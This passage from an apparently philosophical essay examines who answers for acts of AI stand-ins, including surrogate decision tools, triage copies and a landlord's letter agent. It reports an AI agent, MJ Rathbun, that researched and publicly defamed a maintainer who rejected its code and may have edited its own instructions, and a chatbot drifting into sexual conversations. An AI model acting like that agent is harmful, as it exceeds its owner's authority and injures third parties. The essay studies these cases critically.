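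But accepting the risk of an act is different from performing it. Suppose that the agent refuses a repair that the landlord would have ordered at once. Her tenants can fairly ask why she let an imperfect copy decide for her, and they can blame her if the time saved did not justify it. It would be odd, though, to call her callous towards this tenant, whose rail she would have had mended. She is answerable and perhaps accountable for delegating, but the refusal is not attributable to her. The reply gives a good reason to make her pay, but it does not show that the agent's act was her own.

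How far she accepted the risk also depends on what she knew about it. If the maker quoted only a normalised accuracy figure, she could easily have underestimated how often the agent would decide differently than she would.

Some people will also have little choice about using such a system. Sweeney worries that employers might encourage staff to use avatars so that there is always an individual to blame when an automated decision goes wrong. Maya bought her system herself, but an employee who would lose her job by refusing one has not accepted its risks in the same sense. In her case, the argument from voluntary delegation supports blaming the employer, who made the choice, more than the employee.

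### A proxy or a part of the person

Another version of the view treats the system as part of the person rather than as a representative. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI extenders, devices that perform part of their user's thinking. Its example is a taxi driver who finds her way around a city expertly with a navigation app but would be lost without it. Unlike delivery robots, extenders are not autonomous, so the driver and her app form a single agent rather than a team.

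An extender can give someone a responsibility they did not have before. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who wants to respond to other people's feelings but cannot read them. A helmet that detects emotion in faces and voices lets him notice when he has upset someone, so he can no longer be excused on the grounds that he could not tell.

If a stand-in is an extender, it is part of its user. The user does not have to authorise it, so Hobbes's questions about commissions do not arise, and there is no second actor who could be responsible if it goes too far. But an extender can also reduce its user's responsibility. Telakivi and colleagues adopt an account on which a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in the light of moral reasons, and act on that deliberation. Their character Reko, a busy father, starts using an assistant that plans his day and suggests replies to messages.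 After a while, his choices come from the assistant rather than from him, and they conclude that it has undermined his status as a moral agent. By Sweeney's reasoning, in contrast, a person with a full proxy is responsible for more as the proxy does more.

The landlord's agent sends letters without her approval, so it is too autonomous to count as an extender. If it only drafted letters, and she read and sent them, it would fit the description much better, and the letter about the rail would be hers. If she pressed "send" for months without reading, she would be more like Reko, and it is hard to believe that her inattention should excuse her. Telakivi and colleagues partly allow for this. They say the appraisal depends on whether the person chose to use the device and knew the risks, and that Reko would probably recover his capacities if he stopped using it, though dependence can make stopping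 difficult. For people who could easily have stopped, the extended-agency version is close to the argument from accepted risk.

### CarynAI

In May 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie and a company called Forever Voices released CarynAI, a chatbot that imitated her. *The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported that its developers had combined 2,000 hours of Marjorie's videos with the language model GPT-4, and that 1,000 users brought in $71,610 in the first week. The bot soon had sexually explicit conversations with users. PetaPixel's *Influencer Rents Out AI Version of Herself Which Immediately Goes Rogue* (2023) quoted Marjorie as saying that it "was not programmed to do this", and reported that she and the company had designed it to be "flirty and fun".

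In Hobbes's terms, Marjorie was claiming that the actor had exceeded its commission. The OECD's *Influencer's AI Clone Goes Rogue Offering Sexual Chats* (2024) largely accepts her account, describing the bot's replies to aggressive users as contrary to its programming. But a commission depends on context as well as explicit instructions, as it does for Bill and John, and Marjorie was selling strangers a virtual girlfriend. Sternlicht seems right that the team should have expected sexual language, since it would attract many of the users. An author who sets no effective limits on such an actor has a weak claim that it exceeded its commission.

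Later events weaken the claim further. The Conversation reported that the first version became unavailable after Forever Voices' chief executive was arrested for attempted arson. Marjorie then sold the rights to use her digital version to another company, BanterAI, whose bot was supposed to be friendly rather than romantic. Users again became sexually aggressive, and the bot again played along. She ended that version in early 2024 because she felt she no longer controlled it. She knew what the first bot had done when she licensed the second, so she can hardly have been surprised. But she had been horrified when she read the chat logs, and it would be unfair to treat the bot's words as evidence of her own character.

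Forever Voices also kept its own version running after the move to BanterAI. If Marjorie had withdrawn her permission by then, that bot's authority was only pretended, and by Hobbes's rule the company alone should answer for it. Strangers who talked to the bot would have heard the same voice and had no way of knowing whether she still permitted it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, asks whether a person in her position can withdraw such a product on her own once users are attached to it. If she cannot, she no longer has the control that makes it reasonable to treat her as the author.

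Sweeney thinks that people can also judge someone for their choice of proxy, whatever the proxy does. Marjorie told Sternlicht that religious groups had sent her death threats over the bot, which they said went "against god". They objected to her letting a bot represent her at all. The threats confirm that a represented person can be a target of anger about much more than the acts she authorised, though they are not evidence of what she deserved.

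### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on its blog, attributing the rejection to prejudice. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) had described a similar hypothetical case, in which an AI personal assistant hears its owner complain about a coworker and posts lies about the coworker online. The coworker might seek damages from the owner, who had authorised the assistant to post, and the owner might blame the manufacturer.

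The agent's owner came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. Shambaugh published the owner's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner said he had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, respond to comments and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment to him, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

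He said that he had not instructed it to attack Shambaugh and had not reviewed the post before it appeared. Between these denials, his statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". He almost certainly left out a "not", since the rest of the statement makes little sense without it, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also interpreted him as denying that he initiated the post. Nobody has been able to check his account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction or approval, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. In an earlier instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he had found that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that software was running the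 account.

If the owner ordered the attack, he is plainly responsible. If he did not, Hobbes's test is whether the post fell within the agent's commission. Telling an agent to blog about its work and respond as it likes comes close to giving it unlimited authority. The file that set its personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". But the file also included the rule "Don't be an asshole", which the post clearly broke. If a rule that vague were enough to put the attack outside the commission, anyone could escape responsibility by adding a similar line to their agent's instructions. It is more reasonable to ask what the owner did to make the agent follow the rule, and by his own account he did very little.

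The agent's instructions may also have changed. The file containing them included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the owner said he did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. The agent may have written them, in which case the owner did not choose those words. But he did let the agent rewrite its own instructions, which is hard to describe as setting a limit.

MJ Rathbun had its own name and accounts and did not imitate its owner. It did work that he had given it, but nobody who read its blog could have connected it with him. In Floridi's terms, it therefore at most stood in for him, without standing for him, and on Sweeney's account it was not a full proxy whose acts count as his. But if owners were responsible only for full proxies, they could avoid responsibility by staying anonymous. The better reason for blaming this owner is that he released an agent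 that could publish anything, and he hardly supervised it. This reason would apply equally to an agent that represented nobody.

His conduct after the attack is easier to judge. When the agent told him about the negative feedback, he replied "you should act more professional", and he left it running for six days after the post appeared. He made both decisions himself, when he had at least some warning of trouble. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece by the physician Adam Schiavi, calls the excuse that the agent did it "responsibility laundering" and proposes that a named owner should remain answerable even for acts outside the permitted scope. This would abandon Hobbes's limit, since the machine cannot take responsibility for acts its owner disowns.

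### The landlord and the medic

The view fits the landlord well. She authorised the agent to answer her tenants, and tenants ordinarily write about repairs. She cannot complain that it misjudged her, because it wrote what she had nearly always written. She might say that she would have made one of her rare exceptions for a loose stair rail. That reply relies on the epistemic gap, and she still has to explain why she let a program trained on ten years of refusals handle safety complaints unsupervised. The tenant may fairly blame her either way, but the letter shows how little she cared only if she would have refused the repair herself.

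Hobbes's rule that people deal with an actor at their own risk should not count against the tenant. Hobbes was writing about agreements, in which the other party can ask to see the actor's authority and walk away if it is missing. The tenant was reporting a danger in a building where he already lived, and he could not have known the landlord's instructions. Agency law has its own rules for people who could not see a representative's instructions.

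In Triage, the company copied the medic's decisions without asking her to authorise their use at the hospital. She did not send the stand-in there, gained nothing from it and had no opportunity to set limits or withdraw it. She also never accepted the risk of its mistakes, so she cannot be held responsible on that ground. Kozlovski separates authorised replicas of living people from copies made without consent, and asks only about the authorised ones whether the person represented is responsible for what they do. A person copied without consent is more likely to be a victim. If the company presents the ranking as the medic's own judgment, it claims an authority she never gave. Hobbes's argument rests on permission, so it does not support the view, which some people may still hold, that the ranking is hers because she would have made the same one.

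Even if the medic had given permission, she would not have been the author of the ranking. For Hobbes, authority comes from whoever holds the right, and the right to decide the order in which another hospital's surgeons saw their patients belonged to that hospital. She is represented roughly as a bridge is, on someone else's authority. If she had agreed to the copying, she would be answerable only for letting others use her judgment in emergencies. That could still matter a good deal if she knew she tended to favour her own unit and did not tell the company.

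## The view that whoever relies on the system is responsible

Even when the copied person has authorised nothing, somebody has decided to act on the stand-in's answer. In Triage it was the duty officer, and in Treatment it was the daughter and the doctors. Some writers hold whoever relies on the answer responsible, because they see it as evidence, like a letter or a test result, and think that whoever acts on evidence is responsible for the decision. Bioethicists have developed this view most fully, because relatives have long had to guess what an unconscious patient would want.

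### What a surrogate owes the patient

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when an important decision is needed. A surrogate then decides for them. Patients can appoint a surrogate in advance. If they have not, most US states list the relatives who may take the role.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law that US states can adopt, sets out how a surrogate should decide for a patient. If the patient left instructions that cover the situation (an advance directive), the surrogate must follow them. Otherwise, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made, based on any goals and wishes the surrogate knows or can reasonably find out. A surrogate who cannot find out enough should decide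 by the patient's best interests, weighing the risks and benefits of treatment in light of the patient's values and anything the patient communicates now, including signs of pain or pleasure. UK law combines these standards differently, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* notes.

Suppose the woman in Treatment left no directive. Her daughter then has to work out what her mother would have chosen, and under the model law she owes her mother care and loyalty in doing so. She should make a reasonable effort to find out, perhaps by asking her mother's friends or reading old letters. She should also put her mother's wishes ahead of her own. If she favours the operation because she cannot bear to lose her mother, or opposes it because she would have to provide the care afterwards, she should set that reason aside.

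A daughter who does all this may still guess wrong. Few people would blame her, because her ignorance was not her fault. The model law also protects her, since a surrogate who makes a good-faith effort to meet these duties faces no civil or criminal liability for the decision. The Uniform Law Commission explains in its comments that the decision need not be reasonable, so that surrogates can confidently carry out wishes other people would find strange. Utah put matching rules into force in January 2026, in the Utah Code's *Duties of agent or default surrogate* (2025) and *Immunity* (2025). Under the Florida Statutes' *Immunity from liability; weight of proof; presumption* (2024), a surrogate loses protection only if someone shows that bad faith is more likely than not.

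Legal protection doesn't prove that a surrogate acted well. A daughter who acted sincerely but consulted nobody might escape liability, and her brother could still fairly criticise her. The model law also provides ways to stop a bad decision in advance. If a relative who has stepped in is unwilling or unable to meet the surrogate's duties, the doctor may turn to the next person on the list, and a court can block a decision that breaches those duties.

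### How often surrogates guess right

Surrogates often need to be excused for wrongly predicting what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the same team's 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers in these studies asked patients whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical situations, for example a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than relatives assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Several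 studies found that doctors predicted even less accurately.

Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of research on dementia, found median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. One small study in the review, of 50 pairs, linked earlier discussion to better predictions. But *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, concludes from previous research that neither formal nor informal planning easily improves a partner's accuracy.

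Even these figures may flatter surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered hypothetical strokes, and the surrogates predicted 76.5% of the patients' choices. On whether to have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, they were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who said yes for everyone would have done slightly better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

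κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two groups would agree if each kept its proportions of yeses and noes but gave them at random. For the drug it is 0.951, so kappa is κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In another scenario, kappa was slightly below zero.

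Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule about Americans in general that used no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates, who knew the patient personally, were right 78.4% of the time.

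Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

Deciding can also harm the surrogate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a third of surrogates for patients in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Much of the distress seems to come from not knowing what the patient wanted. Hospitals have tried talking to families more often and holding support meetings, but neither reduced the symptoms, and the meetings may have made them worse.

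### The prediction as evidence

Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) to address both problems. They hoped a model of the individual patient would predict more accurately than relatives do and would help surrogates who agonise over having sole responsibility. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, found that no hospital had adopted any such predictor in the 18 years since researchers first suggested one.

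The P4's defenders do not want it to replace the surrogate. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe its output as "another source of evidence" for families and doctors to consider. They want hospitals to adopt policies under which families and doctors "ultimately remain responsible for treatment decisions". Families would receive counselling on how the system works and could normally decline to use it, but the presumption would be to use it if the patient was known to want that.

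Keeping surrogates responsible is in some tension with relieving them of a burden. Earp and colleagues suggest that a prediction could make surrogates feel that the decision is "not solely on their shoulders", although they also hold that it still rests with the family and the doctors. They can partly resolve this tension by separating doubt from responsibility. A daughter who is fairly sure what her mother wanted may suffer less even though the decision is still hers. But if she feels better only because she thinks the system decided, her relief depends on a mistake about who is responsible.

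### Whether a surrogate could refuse to follow it

Critics doubt that families would treat the prediction as one piece of evidence among others. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, imagine Ms. P, who is on a ventilator with failing kidneys. Her children think dialysis would not benefit her, but the system predicts that she would want it, partly because of her Facebook posts from three years ago. The children know that she liked to seem happy online and that her life has since got worse. Even so, people facing a painful choice may find a direct, quantitative answer hard to reject.

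Vasiliki Rahimzadeh, another critic, worries that surrogates who disagree with the system would have to meet a heavier burden of proof. How heavy it ought to be depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose that a daughter is right 68% of the time and a system is right 70.6% of the time, the best result in the Swiss trial of preference prediction. If they disagree about a yes-or-no choice, exactly one of them is right. Assuming that their errors are independent, the probability that it is the system is

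(0.706 × 0.32) / (0.706 × 0.32 + 0.294 × 0.68) ≈ 0.53

This is close to even odds, so the prediction alone gives her little reason to back down. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.90. Real errors would not be fully independent, and a daughter with strong evidence about this particular decision should trust herself more than the average suggests. But disagreeing with the system becomes harder to justify as the system improves.

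Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think people might be morally or even legally obliged to follow a very good predictor. US courts have preferred substituted judgment to best interests when they can apply it, and doctors might regard an accurate prediction as the purest form of substituted judgment. Families would then lose the freedom to choose what they think is best for the patient. Starke and Jox (2024) conclude in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate." They also expect some surrogates and doctors to welcome this, because it spares them a distressing judgment.

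Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a family that does not want to argue with a prediction can choose not to see it. They add that disagreement may be useful, because it could lead a surrogate to explain her reasons and notice that money or her own feelings have influenced her.

A surrogate must follow any wishes she can reasonably find out, so a daughter who refuses to consult an accurate system may have to explain why she ignored an easy way of learning about her mother's wishes. She could say that a prediction is only a guess. That is a good answer when the guess is wrong three times in ten, but a much weaker one when it is nearly always right.

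An anonymous reviewer of the 2026 paper was not persuaded either, and Earp and colleagues printed the objection in a note. The reviewer thought that surrogates might feel obliged to use even a voluntary P4, especially if staff became distressed when families didn't follow a patient's predicted wishes. The reviewer admitted having no good argument that this problem couldn't be overcome, but called the P4 "sort of a Pandora's box" whose influence could spread and be hard to measure. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose small, controlled trials to measure how much pressure families feel.

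Such trials are important to this view of responsibility. A hospital policy can make the daughter answerable, so that her brother can ask her for reasons, but blaming her also requires that she had control over the decision. If nearly every family follows the prediction because staff treat refusal as misconduct, it would be unfair to hold the daughter fully accountable for following it too. The doctors and managers who created the pressure would deserve a larger share of the blame.

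### Showing families what the patient said

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 gives surrogates the wrong kind of help. If the patient's records contain good evidence of her wishes, the family would do better to read it. If they contain none, the model still gives a confident answer, based on patterns it learned from other people. The family usually cannot tell whether an answer reflects the patient's records or those patterns, because training blends her records into the model and nobody can reliably trace an answer back to a particular message.

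Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people was a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. More recently, she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the older opinion because it appears more often. She instead proposes a search tool that would list Alice's statements for and against treatment, with their dates and links to the original conversations, for her family and doctors to weigh.

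This would make it easier to hold relying parties responsible. A daughter who had read the messages could tell her brother which ones persuaded her and why, whereas with only a prediction she could say little more than that she trusted it. However, the tool might reveal an affair or other secrets to the family, and it would give no clear answer when the evidence conflicted. It could also miss an important message, leaving the daughter's reasons incomplete through no fault of hers.

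The argument probably underrates inference. Records can support a prediction without stating it. Park and colleagues found that a model could use interview transcripts to infer many answers that participants had never given. A family might read the same messages and miss the pattern. One of Marchegiani's reviewers noted that nobody yet knows how accurate a P4 would be without direct evidence. Marchegiani answers that it would have to be significantly more accurate than the search tool to justify the loss of transparency. That seems a fair test, but no one has made the comparison.

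### Who should decide how to use a prediction

Patients and surrogates both like the idea of a predictor, but they disagree about who should control it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents wanted a predictor to inform decisions about them if a car accident left them unable to decide. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using one if it made surrogates more accurate. Both studies concerned predictors based mainly on data from similar patients, so opinions of a P4 could differ.

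Nearly all of the surrogates thought that they, not the patient, should decide whether and how to use the tool. They argued that because they had the responsibility, they should have the authority. Earlier research suggests that most patients would disagree, since they prefer the method that best predicts their wishes even if it is harder on their families. The surrogates' argument has some merit, because it is unfair to blame people for decisions they could not control. But their responsibility is to the patient, and it does not obviously entitle them to reject a method that the patient asked for.

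Howard and colleagues suggest a compromise called a soft default. The doctor would give the surrogate the prediction and propose treating the patient accordingly unless the surrogate objected. This was the researchers' own idea, not a finding from the interviews. It could help a daughter who has no idea what her mother wanted, and one who is confident could still object. But a default also allows a decision to go ahead without anyone actively making it. If the daughter is too upset to speak and the doctor takes her silence as consent, the doctor is at least as responsible as she is for relying on the prediction.

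### The daughter who follows and the daughter who overrides

In the original version of Treatment, the daughter accepts the prediction that her mother would refuse surgery, and her mother dies. The daughter had to decide whether to believe the system, so if her brother asks why, she can't just say that the system predicted it. She should be able to tell him what records it used, how often such predictions are wrong and whether she knew anything that counted against this one. Suppose her mother had said a month earlier that she would accept any disability to see her grandchildren grow up. If the daughter kept quiet about this because the prediction spared her a hard decision, she is to blame, even if the prediction was correct. If she looked for contrary evidence and found none, she has the same excuse as any careful surrogate who guesses wrong.

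The doctors may also be responsible. They had to estimate the mother's chances of recovery and explain the system's limits, and they should have made it clear that the daughter could disagree. Some of the surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny patients expensive care. If the doctors presented the prediction as settled because they needed the bed, they would bear most of the blame.

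Suppose the daughter rejects the prediction and asks for the operation. Her mother survives but can no longer walk or speak. The daughter owes her brother an explanation here too, and how good it is depends on her reasons. If the system relied on messages from a bleak year after a divorce, and her mother had since become much happier, the daughter was using substituted judgment and had better evidence than the system did. She could also argue that her mother refused treatment only out of fear. Earp and colleagues would accept that kind of reason, since they want the P4 to follow a patient's deeper values rather than, for example, a fear of needles. But if she simply could not face losing her mother, she put her own wishes first, even if her mother turns out to be glad to be alive.

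People who become disabled often adapt better than they expected, and Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think a P4 would copy a patient's mistaken expectations. The daughter might have overridden the prediction because she believed her mother would adapt. This reason is harder to classify. Unless she also thought her mother would have accepted that argument at the time, she was deciding by her mother's best interests, which the model law allows only when she cannot find out her mother's wishes.

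The two daughters owe their mother the same care and loyalty, but the one who overrides the system will probably find her choice harder to defend. The doctors could cite the prediction as a sign that she was neglecting her duties and ask her brother to decide instead. She will also see her mother's disability every day, while the daughter who followed the system may never learn whether it was wrong. Starke and Jox point out that nobody can check an end-of-life decision afterwards the way doctors can often check a diagnosis. Even a patient who recovers may not be able to say whether the decision was right, because illness can change what people want. So it would be a mistake to judge either daughter mainly by what happened next.

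The surrogate's excuse does not easily apply to Triage. The daughter has to find out what her mother would want, so a careful attempt to match her mother's choice is a good defence. The duty officer has to treat the casualties in a justifiable order, and the man ranked twelfth never asked anyone to follow the medic's judgment. A close match with the medic is a defence only if the duty officer had good reason to think that she ranks casualties well. With thirty casualties arriving, he may have had no time to check. If so, the hospital that gave him the system has to show that it checked.

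### Patients with no surrogate

Some patients have no relative or friend who can decide for them. Earp and colleagues think these patients may have the most to gain from a P4, since it is hard to imagine a better way of estimating what they wanted. They acknowledge that such patients are especially vulnerable and call for institutional safeguards, but do not say who should make the final decision.

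The law offers few candidates for surrogate. Under the model law, only a human being can be an appointed agent or a relative or friend who steps in, so the system cannot be the surrogate. The last person on its list is an adult who has shown special care for the patient and knows the patient's values, but a patient who is alone has no such person. A court can appoint a guardian, but often not quickly enough for someone who has just had a stroke. The Utah Legislature's *Health Care Decisions Act Amendments* (2025) let a health care provider act as surrogate in limited circumstances, and the list in the Utah Code ends with a designated physician.

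People can at least question a doctor in that position. But surrogates are partly meant to be a check on doctors, and the Uniform Law Commission gave this as a reason for not letting doctors choose freely among a patient's relatives. When a doctor both treats the patient and interprets the prediction, nobody performs that check. The doctor may also lack the protection given to those who follow a surrogate's decision, because it covers decisions made by another person, not predictions.

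The doctor also knows too little about the patient for relying on the system to be a considered judgment. The daughter could compare the prediction with forty years of memories, however unreliable, but the doctor has probably never spoken to the patient. If the woman in Treatment had been alone and had never agreed to the system's use, the doctor could explain why they consulted it and the hospital could explain why it bought it, but neither could say whether it was right about her.

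## The view that those who build the system and choose whom it copies are responsible

Before a duty officer follows a ranking, or a doctor accepts a prediction about a stranger, other people have already made most of the important choices behind it. In Triage, someone at the company decided to copy this medic instead of a colleague with different habits, and to sell the result to a small hospital. Those who hold makers responsible regard these as the decisive moral choices because they shaped how the system would rank every casualty. The company also had months to consider its choices, while the duty officer had only minutes to decide whether to follow the ranking.

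### Devices that settle a moral question for their user

Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, starts from an implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the heart back to normal. His character Jane has had one for three years when it fires repeatedly during a meeting at work. Each shock feels like a kick from a horse, and her doctors tell her that the device performed perfectly. Near the end of her life, Jane might no longer want to be resuscitated, but the device would still shock her heart if it were on, and she cannot switch it off herself. Its setting therefore determines the answer to a moral question about her care. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy and holds that it acts for whoever chose the setting.

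Millar models the idea on human surrogates, who must put the patient's wishes ahead of their own. Doctors once ignored this standard. They decided for their patients, and often lied to them on principle, until informed consent became the norm. Millar thinks designers bring the old practice back, usually without noticing, when they fix a moral setting without the user's informed consent. He wants designers to explain what each choice means and require users to choose such settings explicitly. Designers can guard against a patient switching off a defibrillator by mistake without blocking a competent patient's deliberate decision to do so.

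In Millar's other example, Steve's self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If the manufacturer programmed it to protect its passenger, it acts on the manufacturer's behalf, even though Steve may believe he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar adds that leaving Steve out of the decision is paternalistic even if the car does what he would have wanted.

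That last claim matters for stand-ins because their makers will naturally defend themselves by pointing to a close match. Suppose the developers in Treatment built a model of the patient without asking her. On Millar's reasoning, they wronged her even if the prediction was right, because the decision whether a model should stand in for her was hers.

His remedy works better for Jane than for Steve. Millar wants Steve to choose because Steve's life is at risk, but the child's life is also at risk, and the child has no say. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. The company in Triage could let the duty officer adjust the medic's settings, but the man ranked twelfth would have no more say than before. Millar gives good reasons to treat the choice of settings as a moral decision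 that designers must answer for. When the decision affects third parties, designers cannot meet that responsibility just by handing the choice to the user.

### A cautious medic, copied a thousand times

Thoma's main question is on whose behalf an artificial agent decides. It might act for the people who would otherwise have faced each decision, such as drivers or rescue coordinators, whom she calls low-level agents. Or it might act for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many systems at once. She calls choosing between them the moral proxy problem. The choice affects how the system should be designed because, Thoma argues, the right decision for low-level agents can differ from the right decision for high-level agents whenever there is risk.

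A risk-averse person might take £100 for certain over an even chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Thoma thinks this can be reasonable even when lives are at stake, and her rescue example fits Triage well. Suppose that the surgeons can do one of two things:

- Option A saves one person for certain.
- Option B has a one-in-two chance of saving three people, and otherwise saves nobody.

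Option B saves 1.5 people on average, but a cautious medic who faces the choice once may reasonably prefer A, because she cannot accept a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma finds A even easier to defend if B's chance of success is only 34%, although B would still save very slightly more people on average, at 1.02.

Now suppose that the company copies this caution into systems that face the same choice in 1,000 unrelated emergencies. Always choosing A saves exactly 1,000 people. For B, the figures are

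average = 1,000 × 0.5 × 3 = 1,500

standard deviation = 3 × √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 47

The standard deviation measures how much the total typically differs from its average, so about 95% of the time B would save between 1,407 and 1,593 people. For B to do worse than A, its total would have to be more than ten standard deviations below average.

| Number of choices | Saved by always choosing A | Saved by always choosing B, on average | Standard deviation for B | Chance that B saves fewer than A |
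|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 100 (Thoma's example) | 100 | 150 | 15 | Under 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | Practically zero |

Copying the cautious medic everywhere therefore loses about 500 lives, a loss that no single medic ever faced. A thousand medics who each chose A could each defend the choice, but the company cannot use the same defence, because it chose a policy for all 1,000 emergencies at once.

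The company might say that caution is the decent default when it doesn't know how much risk the patients would accept. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule of this kind. You need your passengers' permission to drive them with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because you were fixing the belts. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, object that the rule counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but overlooks the harm of depriving them of a gain. The objection seems right here, since the 500 people B would have saved have lost as much as anyone could.

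But the calculation assumes that the emergencies are independent and that the one-in-two estimate is correct, so it doesn't show that makers should always override a cautious person. Option B beats A on average only if its true chance of success is above one in three. If the software puts that chance at 50% when it is really 30%, B saves about 900 people instead of 1,500, and repeating the choice makes it more certain that B will do worse than A. Some people avoid gambles because they distrust the stated odds, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call ambiguity aversion. If that is why the medic is cautious, her caution may be worth copying until the company has tested its estimates.

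Thoma does not conclude that systems should always act for high-level agents. In favour of the high-level view, she says that programmers do settle many decisions at once. She also discusses an argument from luck. If two people use identical cars in the same way and only one meets an emergency, it seems unfair to hold only the unlucky one responsible. Against the view, she says that people reasonably disagree about risk, so perhaps technology companies should not impose one answer on everyone. Users are also closer to the harm and may have to live with the memory of it. Designing for high-level agents would also give companies or governments control over decisions that many separate people used to make.

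She also thinks it is hard to divide responsibility between designers and users. If designers build in the caution that users want, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths. If they build in indifference to risk, it seems unfair to blame users for gambles they would never have taken. Anyone who will have to answer for a decision has some claim to have it framed from their own point of view, and no design can satisfy all these claims.

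The triage case avoids some of this difficulty because the duty officer did not ask for the medic's caution and could not adjust it. Thoma suggests that if designers try to follow users' values but give users no control over the design, most of the responsibility should stay with the designers. A company that copies an outsider's values and gives the hospital no control has even less reason to share the blame for those values with the hospital. The hospital would bear more of the blame if it had known about the medic's caution and bought the system for that reason.

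### Tracing harm back to the people who delegated

Both arguments depend on what makers decide in advance. Porter argues that makers can be responsible for a later harm because of an earlier choice, even if they did not foresee the harm and could not have stopped it. Philosophers call this tracing, and Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy is an example. Porter extends tracing to people who act through a machine.

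In Porter's main example, Jacinta is on her way to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a child runs out between parked cars. Striped shadows from the trees confuse the sensors. The car asks Jacinta to take over, but too late, and it injures the child. Porter assumes that nobody was negligent and finds three points at which people delegated the driving:

- The engineers trained, tested and limited the system, which Porter calls binding it.
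- The regulators approved it for use on the road.
- Jacinta told it to drive.

All of these people are principals, and under the principal-proxy tracing principle the system's results are attributable to each of them as if they had acted personally. The principle requires that someone deliberately hands over the task (instigation), that the system takes a human's place in it (substitution), and that the principals approve the system to act in their name (authorisation). Instigation alone is not enough. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Jacinta, the regulators and the engineers meet these conditions to different degrees. The car takes Jacinta's place at the wheel, but how it drives mainly reflects the engineers' decisions, so Porter treats it as a proxy for both.

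Porter uses "attributable" to mean that the principals are open to moral appraisal and can be asked to justify their decision to delegate. This is closer to what Shoemaker calls answerability than to what he calls attributability. The engineers have to explain themselves to the child's mother, but the crash need not be evidence of their character.

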